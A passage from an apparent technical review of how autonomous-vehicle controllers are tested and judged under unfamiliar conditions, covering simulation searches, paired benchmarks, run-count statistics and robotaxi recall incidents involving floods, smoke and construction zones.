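Random changes waste many tests on scenes that any controller can handle, so Yousefizadeh and colleagues use a simulator to search for scenes that expose faults. Their program keeps one collection of driving scenes and another of changes, such as rain or an extra pedestrian. It simulates combinations of the two and scores each by how badly the car breaks the relation. It then mixes and alters the highest-scoring scenes and changes to produce new ones, while keeping some dissimilar ones so that it doesn't find the same fault repeatedly. On the driving system Interfuser, this search found more severe and more varied violations than a random search. Yousefizadeh and colleagues also count needless hard braking as a fault, for example when the vehicle ahead is far away.

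A later study by the same group, Yousefizadeh and colleagues, compares two versions of the software by searching for scenes in which one breaks the relation much more than the other. This is useful because an update that shortens journeys could also stop the car from slowing in rain. To keep the scenes realistic, the search starts from recorded driving conditions and penalises scenes that differ greatly from them.

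### Metamorphic relations as runtime monitors

*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) uses metamorphic relations during driving. For example, its monitor flips the camera picture left to right and gives it to the driving model, which should steer by the same angle in the opposite direction. If the model steers 10° right on the real picture but only 4° left on the flipped one, the uncertainty score is 6. The monitor raises an alarm when a smoothed score exceeds a threshold based on scores from the training data. Each relation requires only one extra run of the driving model.

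On a small physical vehicle, the monitor detected up to 65% of external problems, such as fog, and up to 100% of faults in the driving model. In simulation, the figures were 54% and 88%. All five of the monitor's relations concern steering, so it doesn't check whether the car's speed is suitable, although an alarm could make the car slow down.

*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) uses an image generator to add snow and treats a change in the model's output as a warning. This method predicted 141 of 196 simulated crashes, compared with 108 for an autoencoder monitor. Zhang et al. report that 66% of their method's alarms were correct, compared with 37% of the autoencoder's, but they tested their method on 480 normal cases and the autoencoder on 2,848. With 2,848 normal cases and the same 15% false-alarm rate,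 only about 25% of their method's alarms would be correct. The image generator is also too slow for use on the road.

### Driving the same route twice

In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions change what it encounters next, whereas recorded clips play the same way whatever the controller does. For example, a car that slows has more time to detect a pedestrian, and one that stops may block the road. Most closed-loop tests use a simulator, because a simulated crash hurts nobody.

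*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced CARNOVEL, an early benchmark for driving in unfamiliar scenes. Controllers learn to drive in one simulated town, then face roundabouts, hills and unusual turns that the town didn't have. The benchmark measures successful trips, rule violations, whether a controller's uncertainty predicts trouble, and how often the controller succeeds in new scenes where methods that ignore uncertainty fail.

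Filos and colleagues tested a planner in which several networks rate each possible path, and the car takes the path whose lowest rating is highest. This planner completed 42% of roundabout trips, compared with 20% for a similar planner with one network. Each figure comes from ten trials on each of five routes.

A success rate of 42% doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity, because roundabouts may be hard even for a controller trained on them. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) helps separate unfamiliarity from the difficulty of the route itself by using 100 pairs of short routes in the simulator CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains an unfamiliar change, such as animals in place of pedestrians or hay bales across the road. A rule-based program with full information about the simulated world succeeded on 97%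 of the familiar routes and 95% of the changed ones, so the changes barely affected its success rate.

The seven learned models' success rates were on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the familiar ones. SimLingo's fell from 79% to 55%. Success rates fell most when the car had to do something it had rarely seen in training, such as wait at a fully blocked road. The models usually kept following the lane instead of stopping. When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo collided in 87% of runs, and in at least one of these it had planned to slow down.

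Scores have risen quickly since then. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports that the driving model AutoMoT by itself succeeded on 64% of Fail2Drive's routes, and on 89% with additional software, averaged over familiar and changed routes. The best earlier sensor-based model averaged about 70%. However, the developers had extended the software to handle Fail2Drive's conditions, so the 89% score doesn't show how the software would respond to a change they hadn't prepared it for.

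Weather tests also benefit from pairing, which means running the same routes in each kind of weather. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) ran two models on 100 routes with roadworks, jaywalkers or hidden pedestrians, but used different routes for each kind of weather. One model, LEAD, got stuck on 11 of 34 routes on a clear day and 13 of 33 in fog at dusk. Sahu and colleagues suggest that LEAD hesitates in moderate visibility, but a difference of two routes could easily be due to chance or to the routes themselves. *WZPlanner* (2026) repeats all 76 of its scenarios in clear daylight, fog at dusk and a storm at night, so it can compare the same route in each.

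Pairing also makes it easier to tell a real effect from chance, because only the pairs with different outcomes matter. In the dark-patch test, 39 scenes led to a collision only when the patch hid the hazard, and six only when the view was clear. Such an uneven split would be extremely unlikely if the patch made no difference. Fang and colleagues report that adapting the model TransFuser++ to noisy pictures reduced its collision rate from 70% to 40%, but they used only ten routes. At best, three routes improved and none got worse. Even if the adaptation made no difference, three changed outcomes would all be improvements one time in eight.

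In a closed-loop test, slowing can change what the car encounters later in the run. The car may reach a crossing after a pedestrian has left and avoid a collision without detecting anyone. To account for this, the tester can start the pedestrian moving when the car reaches a certain point, or repeat the run with different timings. Repeating each condition unchanged also shows how much results vary by chance.

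### Testing on a track

Simulated fog and ice are only as accurate as the simulator, so some tests need physical fog and slippery surfaces. A test centre can make fog by spraying fine droplets into a closed tunnel, and can reduce grip by wetting smooth tiles. The tester measures the visibility or friction, places a dummy on the road and runs the car along the same stretch with and without the fog or reduced grip. A slippery strip that looks like ordinary wet road is an especially useful test, because the car may have no visual warning. The tester should record the car's speed as it enters the strip and its response once the tyres begin to slip.

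*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tested a real vehicle under natural disturbances, including mud on the windscreen, raindrops, glare and wet roads. The study covers more than 48 hours of driving, but its final tests had only three runs per condition. These tests measured whether the car finished the route, how far it strayed from its path and how steadily it steered, so a car could do well on all three measures without slowing down.

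### Scoring safety and performance together

A score that measures only safety favours a controller that always moves slowly, and a score that combines safety with comfort can have the same fault. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) criticises the comfort score in Bench2Drive, a widely used driving benchmark, because a car can raise it by standing still. Testers should therefore report collisions and journey time separately, and compare the controller with simple alternatives.

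Suppose 10% of 10 km trips are foggy. A car travels at 33.8 m/s normally and 19.8 m/s when it slows, the two speeds in the fog requirement. Its chance of a collision is 5% on a foggy trip at full speed, 0.1% on a foggy trip at the lower speed and 0.05% in clear air at either speed. Five controllers would then give these results:

| Controller | Trips driven slowly | Average journey | Collisions per 100,000 trips |
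|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0% | 4.9 min | 545 |
| Slows on random trips | 17% | 5.5 min | 462 |
| Slows on 80% of foggy and 10% of clear trips | 17% | 5.5 min | 153 |
| Slows on foggy trips only | 10% | 5.3 min | 55 |
| Always slow | 100% | 8.4 min | 55 |

The third controller has far fewer collisions than the first, but some of that improvement could come from slowing more often, not from recognising fog. The second controller slows on the same share of trips without looking at the weather, so the difference between its collision figure (462) and the third's (153) shows the benefit of recognising fog. Kahn and colleagues' constant penalty, described earlier, served a similar purpose. The always-slow controller is as safe as the perfect one but takes 3.1 minutes longer per trip.

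Needless slowing has to be tested separately. Some of Fail2Drive's routes contain harmless changes, such as roadworks in another lane or pedestrians standing safely on the pavement. On these routes, the average speeds of SimLingo and another model, PlanT 2.0, fell by about 10%, while the other models maintained theirs. Gerstenecker and colleagues also found that PlanT 2.0 swerved to avoid a mailbox that wasn't in its path, which could have caused a collision.

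Testers also need to measure how long the system takes to respond to a change. To meet the fog requirement with gentle braking, the car must begin to brake within a second. A monitor that waits 3.4 seconds for repeated alarms would fail even if it detected every fog bank. In a simulator, the tester knows exactly when the visibility fell and can measure each part of the delay.

Even a quick response may come too late if the car is already going too fast. In one of Sahu and colleagues' scenes, a child ran across the road on a stormy night. SimLingo hit the child at 35.9 km/h, 0.65 seconds after the child became visible. At that speed, a car with a half-second reaction time needs about 18 m to stop on a wet road with μ = 0.4, and it covers only 6.5 m in 0.65 seconds. LEAD had 1.2 seconds and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. Sahu and colleagues propose reducing a model's score by a fifth for every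 collision it didn't brake for, but a tester should also score the car's speed before the child appeared.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a car completes 300 independent runs in fog without a collision. If its true chance of a collision per run is p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

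$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 runs, p is about 1%. The test therefore can't rule out one collision in every hundred foggy trips, which is ten times the first section's example limit of 0.1%. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1% would take 2,995 runs without a collision. If each run covers 10 km at 19.8 m/s, that is about 420 hours of driving in fog. If one collision occurs, the number of runs needed to support a 1% limit rises from about 300 to about 470.

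The same calculation applies to missed changes. To show that a monitor catches at least 95% of dangerous situations, a tester needs 59 independent situations with no misses. Three successes in the three-run vehicle tests would still be compatible with a failure rate of 63%.

Repeating a run doesn't always add new evidence. If the 300 runs consist of 30 routes driven ten times each, and the car does the same thing each time it drives a route, the tester has only 30 independent results. The upper limit is then about 9.5%, not 1%. The calculation also assumes that the developer hasn't used the test routes to improve the controller, or kept testing new versions until one passed.

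The limit applies only to the mix of conditions that the tester sampled. If the 300 runs are divided equally between fog, rain and ice, the limit for each is about 3%, and the runs provide no evidence about floodwater. A search for difficult scenes can show that a fault exists, but it can't show how often the fault will matter, because it selects scenes in which the controller fails. The tester needs a representative sample of trips to estimate that rate.

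## Judging the behaviour in service

A fleet on public roads meets conditions that nobody included in a test. Most of the public evidence on how it responds comes from American robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. This section refers often to Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. When a company decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must send a recall report to NHTSA. NHTSA publishes the report, but it is the company's own account. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means new software or a limit on where the cars may go.

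### Slowing for water that called for a stop

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable" floodwater and continued at reduced speed. Electrek (2026) reported that the water swept the car into Salado Creek in San Antonio, Texas. Nobody was hurt.

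The car had detected the change and slowed down, but slowing was the wrong response. A lower speed shortens the stopping distance in fog, but it hardly reduces the danger in deep water, where a car floats once it displaces its own weight of water. A 2,200 kg car with a 9 m² underside floats when about 25 cm of its body is under water. If the underside is 15 cm above the road, the water is then about 40 cm deep. Shallower water can still carry part of the car's weight, which reduces its grip and allows a current to push it sideways.

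Stopping before the water and finding another road would have been safer. At 40 mph, a car with a half-second reaction time needs about 50 m to stop on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4. Waymo doesn't say how far the car was from the water when it detected it.

On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. These limits make a car less likely to meet a flooded road, but they don't change what it does if it meets one. Waymo said it was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA told it to describe that remedy in an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have announced one by early December 2026.

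Floods disrupted Waymo's service again on 18 November, when several cars in San Francisco could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, an entry in an online register of incidents, lists one car that blocked a flooded junction and another that was disabled elsewhere. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m. The April limits concerned faster roads, so they may not have applied to these streets.

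### Smoke and closed lanes

In the flood, the car recognised the hazard but responded too weakly. In other cases, the software recognised the change late or not at all. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke".

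A trigger based on detection range, like the one in the fog requirement, could have slowed the vehicle before it reached the scene, provided that the smoke reduced its estimate of that range. Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires, then on 15 July released new software to all its vehicles in use on public roads. The recall covered 105 vehicles. Zoox reports no other event of this kind.

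Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones lasted longer. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes the May incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

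Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and let remote staff help more. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

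Slowing inside a construction zone makes a collision with a worker less severe, but the car still shouldn't be there. In Phoenix, a car that recognised the sign could have stayed off the ramp and taken another road, which was a better choice than any that remained once the car was on the closed freeway.

The closed-lane incidents continued after the update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police running a "traffic break", in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that it would have been safer to slow down and stay behind the patrol car.

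California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction stays in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that Waymo must show that its system can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that the DMV has set no timetable.

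Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, and issued two recalls that each covered 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a problem Waymo had already fixed. The other was for the closed lanes, and at the end of November Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy. By early December there was no report that California had lifted its restriction.

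### Why caution that is harmless in one car can jam a fleet

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars detected the dark signals, which they treat as four-way stops, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm its choice before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

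If one car waits a minute for an answer, it delays a few other drivers. A large fleet is different because a power cut makes many cars ask at once. Let N be the number of cars, λ the number of requests a car makes per hour of driving, and C the number of requests the remote team can answer per hour. A waiting car makes no new requests. When demand exceeds what the team can handle, the queue therefore grows until the cars still driving make exactly C requests an hour. The number of cars waiting is then

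$$N_{\text{waiting}} = N - \frac{C}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and its team can answer 400 requests for help an hour. On an ordinary day, each car needs help once every ten hours, which makes 80 requests an hour, and hardly any car waits. In a power cut, each moving car needs help once an hour. The queue then grows until only 400 cars are driving and the other 400 are waiting, for about an hour each. If the company doubles the fleet without enlarging the team, still only 400 cars are driving, and the other 1,200 wait for three hours each.

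Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to apply this formula to its fleet, but its explanation is consistent with the formula. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. Smith also speculates that the mobile network may have failed, the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or the software for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse.

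The cars could have been cautious in safer ways. A car could have waited at the kerb instead of in a junction, or treated the junction as a four-way stop and crossed without asking. Waymo could also have withdrawn cars as soon as the queue began to grow. It eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

Afterwards, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This lowers λ in the formula, but it also removes some of the human checks, and Waymo doesn't say how often those checks had prevented a mistake. Smith wants a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition that would rule out simply pausing in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

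Correcting excessive caution can also make a controller too incautious. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo's description of the defect mentions features designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles.

### When the cautious manoeuvre does the harm

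In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox after two of its vehicles braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind, injuring both riders. Shepardson reports for Reuters that the agency closed the investigation, which covered 258 vehicles, in April 2025 after Zoox recalled them to update the software. Shepardson doesn't say what the vehicles had detected. If nothing ahead called for hard braking, it would have been safer to continue or to slow gently.

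The danger to a following vehicle depends strongly on how hard the car in front brakes. Suppose a motorcycle follows 15 m behind a car, both travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the rider takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car also brakes at 6 m/s², the motorcycle hits it after about 2.4 seconds, at a relative speed of 32 km/h. If the car brakes at 2 m/s², the gap never falls below 11 m. A monitor with frequent false alarms should therefore trigger only gentle braking, unless there is separate evidence of an obstacle.

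Steering away can also cause a crash. In Las Vegas in April 2025, a car slowly approached the road from a driveway, and an empty Zoox vehicle predicted that it would keep moving. The Zoox slowed and steered right, but the other car stopped to let it pass. The Zoox braked hard but still hit it. Nobody was injured. Zoox updated the software and recalled 270 vehicles. Braking earlier without changing course might have avoided the collision, because it would have relied less on a correct prediction.

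The most serious case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company that belonged to General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 6 m. Pulling over is often a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here the only safe choice was to stay still until someone had checked around and under the car. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay still after such a collision.

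### Slowing, stopping, rerouting and not entering

These cases suggest that a designer should choose the response to suit the hazard, and not just make the same response stronger as uncertainty rises. The options also run out at different times:

| Response | Last chance to choose it | Where it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not entering the area | Before the trip, or before the car reaches the area | Hazards that someone can forecast or has announced, such as storms and planned closures | Lost service, including on days when nothing happens |
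| Rerouting | The last junction before the hazard | A blocked or flooded road with an open alternative | A longer trip, possibly on unsuitable roads |
| Stopping | One stopping distance before the hazard | A hazard that the car must not enter at any speed | Blocked traffic and collisions from behind |
| Slowing | While a lower speed can still reduce the danger | Poor visibility and low grip | Little help when the road itself is impassable |

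When a car can't determine whether a flooded road is passable, it can combine these responses by slowing while it is still far away, using the extra time to estimate the depth, and stopping or turning off the road if the estimate is still uncertain at the last safe point. The car in San Antonio slowed because of this uncertainty but mistakenly drove on without resolving it.

Rerouting works only if the car can handle the alternative route. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) for a proposed set of rules notes that a detour ordered by officials may take a vehicle off its normal route. Hogan gives the example of police diverting a robotaxi onto a highway where it isn't allowed. The car may then have to stop in a safe place and ask for help, so the company needs enough staff to answer.

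Pausing service avoids these problems if the warning comes early enough. St. Clair (2026) reported in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* that, after the November flooding, Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service ahead of more rain and unusually high tides. The pause of 18 November had come after some cars were already stuck. As with switching to a backup controller, pausing a fleet has a deadline. If trips last up to 20 minutes and the drive back to a depot takes another 30, the company must stop accepting passengers at least 50 minutes before the streets flood.

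The formula for alarm thresholds also works for weather limits. If running the service on a day when streets flood does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause, the company should pause whenever the chance of flooding exceeds about 5%. A full comparison would also include the risks to passengers who switch to human drivers during the storm. The company can reduce the disruption by closing only low-lying streets. Waymo told Traffic Technology Today that it was limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur.

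California's 2026 rules let emergency officials make this decision for the company. They can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter and must leave if already inside, according to Sierra Daily News. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* gives a two-minute limit for directing a fleet to leave or avoid the area. Such a zone might have kept cars out of the smoke or the blacked-out junctions, but only if an official had known about the danger in time. A car stuck in traffic also can't leave when directed to.

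### Company accounts and regulators' findings

Some documents about an incident are better evidence than others. A recall report is a company's formal admission that a defect exists, and it often contains details that nobody outside the company could know. But the company also decides how to describe the cause. Waymo's flood report describes the event in two sentences and doesn't mention that the car ended up in a creek.

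A letter from NHTSA acknowledging a recall adds little independent evidence. For example, the letter describing the interim flood remedy closely follows Waymo's own description. Opening an investigation shows only that the agency has a concern, and closing one after a recall doesn't prove the new software works.

California's freeway restriction rests on the DMV's finding that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", because cars kept entering active construction zones after the corrective measures that followed the May incidents. Waymo told reporters that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company also stressed that the incident on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries. The DMV and Waymo mostly agree on the facts but disagree on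 whether repeated entries without a collision are serious enough to stop the service, and workers in a closed lane have good reason to side with the DMV.

Waymo provides the main account of what happened inside the system during the power cut. Its figure of more than 7,000 dark signals includes only successful crossings. Without the number of cars that stopped and waited, nobody can calculate how often the cautious behaviour failed.

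### Why incidents don't give rates

Calculating an incident rate requires a count of incidents and a measure of exposure, such as the distance driven in the same conditions. The construction-zone recalls give only the counts, with 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If Waymo drove three times as far on freeways in the later period, the number of entries per kilometre fell by about 72%. If it drove half as far, the number rose by about 69%. The counts show that the June software didn't end the problem, but they can't show whether it helped without the distances driven.

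The entries aren't independent either. The first 13 happened on only three dates, probably because cars with the same software respond in the same way to the same closure. This makes the true rate less certain than it would be with 13 independent events. The lists may also be incomplete, because Waymo mentions "other events" in May without describing them. The two recalls may also define an entry differently.

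Overall crash rates account for exposure but can hide a dangerous condition. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million kilometres in all conditions. A fleet with an 82% lower rate would have 0.18. It could reach that figure with ten injury crashes per million kilometres in heavy rain, if only 1% of its distance was driven there, and about 0.08 everywhere else. Its injury crash rate in heavy rain would then be ten times that of human drivers, even though its overall rate was much lower.

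### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer, such as a regulator or an insurer, should start with a log of every slowdown, stop and detour the system made because of uncertainty. Each entry should give the time, place, weather, software version, monitor score, detection range, and speed before and after. It should also show how hard the car braked and how close the vehicle behind came, so the reviewer can see whether the response created a new danger.

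Someone has to decide which alarms were false. If nothing happens after a slowdown, the alarm may still have been correct, because the slowdown may have prevented a crash. The company can replay the scene in a simulator without the slowdown to see whether a crash follows, and outside reviewers can check a sample of the alarms.

Missed changes are harder to find because the car didn't react, so nothing was logged. The reviewer therefore needs a random sample of driving in which the car didn't react. Suppose a fleet logs 2,000 slowdowns in a month, of which 400 were responses to a real danger. The rest of its driving is divided into 500,000 one-minute segments, and a random sample of 2,000 of these contains four missed dangers. That suggests about 1,000 missed dangers in the month, so the monitor caught roughly 400 of 1,400, or 29%. Because the sample contained only four, the share caught could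 plausibly be between 14% and 60%.

An outside record of conditions gives a more precise answer for less work. For example, a road authority's list of planned closures shows how many closed lanes the cars passed, and the reviewer can check how many of those the software recognised and how early. Weather stations and fire-service records could do the same for flooding and smoke, though they would miss small or short-lived hazards.

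To judge fleet-wide effects, the reviewer should ask how long cars waited for remote help and how many were stopped in traffic lanes at the same time. The company should report its worst hours separately, because a yearly average would obscure a few bad hours. It can also rehearse a power cut by sending its remote team a simulated surge of requests. Smith adds that after an incident, the company should explain what happened, what it still doesn't know, and when it actually made each change.

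Finally, the reviewer needs crash rates by condition, with the distance driven in each and a comparison with human drivers on similar roads in similar weather. Many of these rates will be uncertain. A fleet that has driven a million kilometres in heavy rain without an injury crash could still have a true rate of three per million kilometres, by the calculation used for test runs.

Weather limits make a fleet's safety harder to judge, because a fleet that stays parked in every storm has no crashes in storms but also collects no evidence that it could drive in them safely. The company can collect that evidence by testing with a trained person at the wheel, as Waymo says it is doing on freeways. The reviewer should then ask how often that person had to take over and what the car would have done otherwise.
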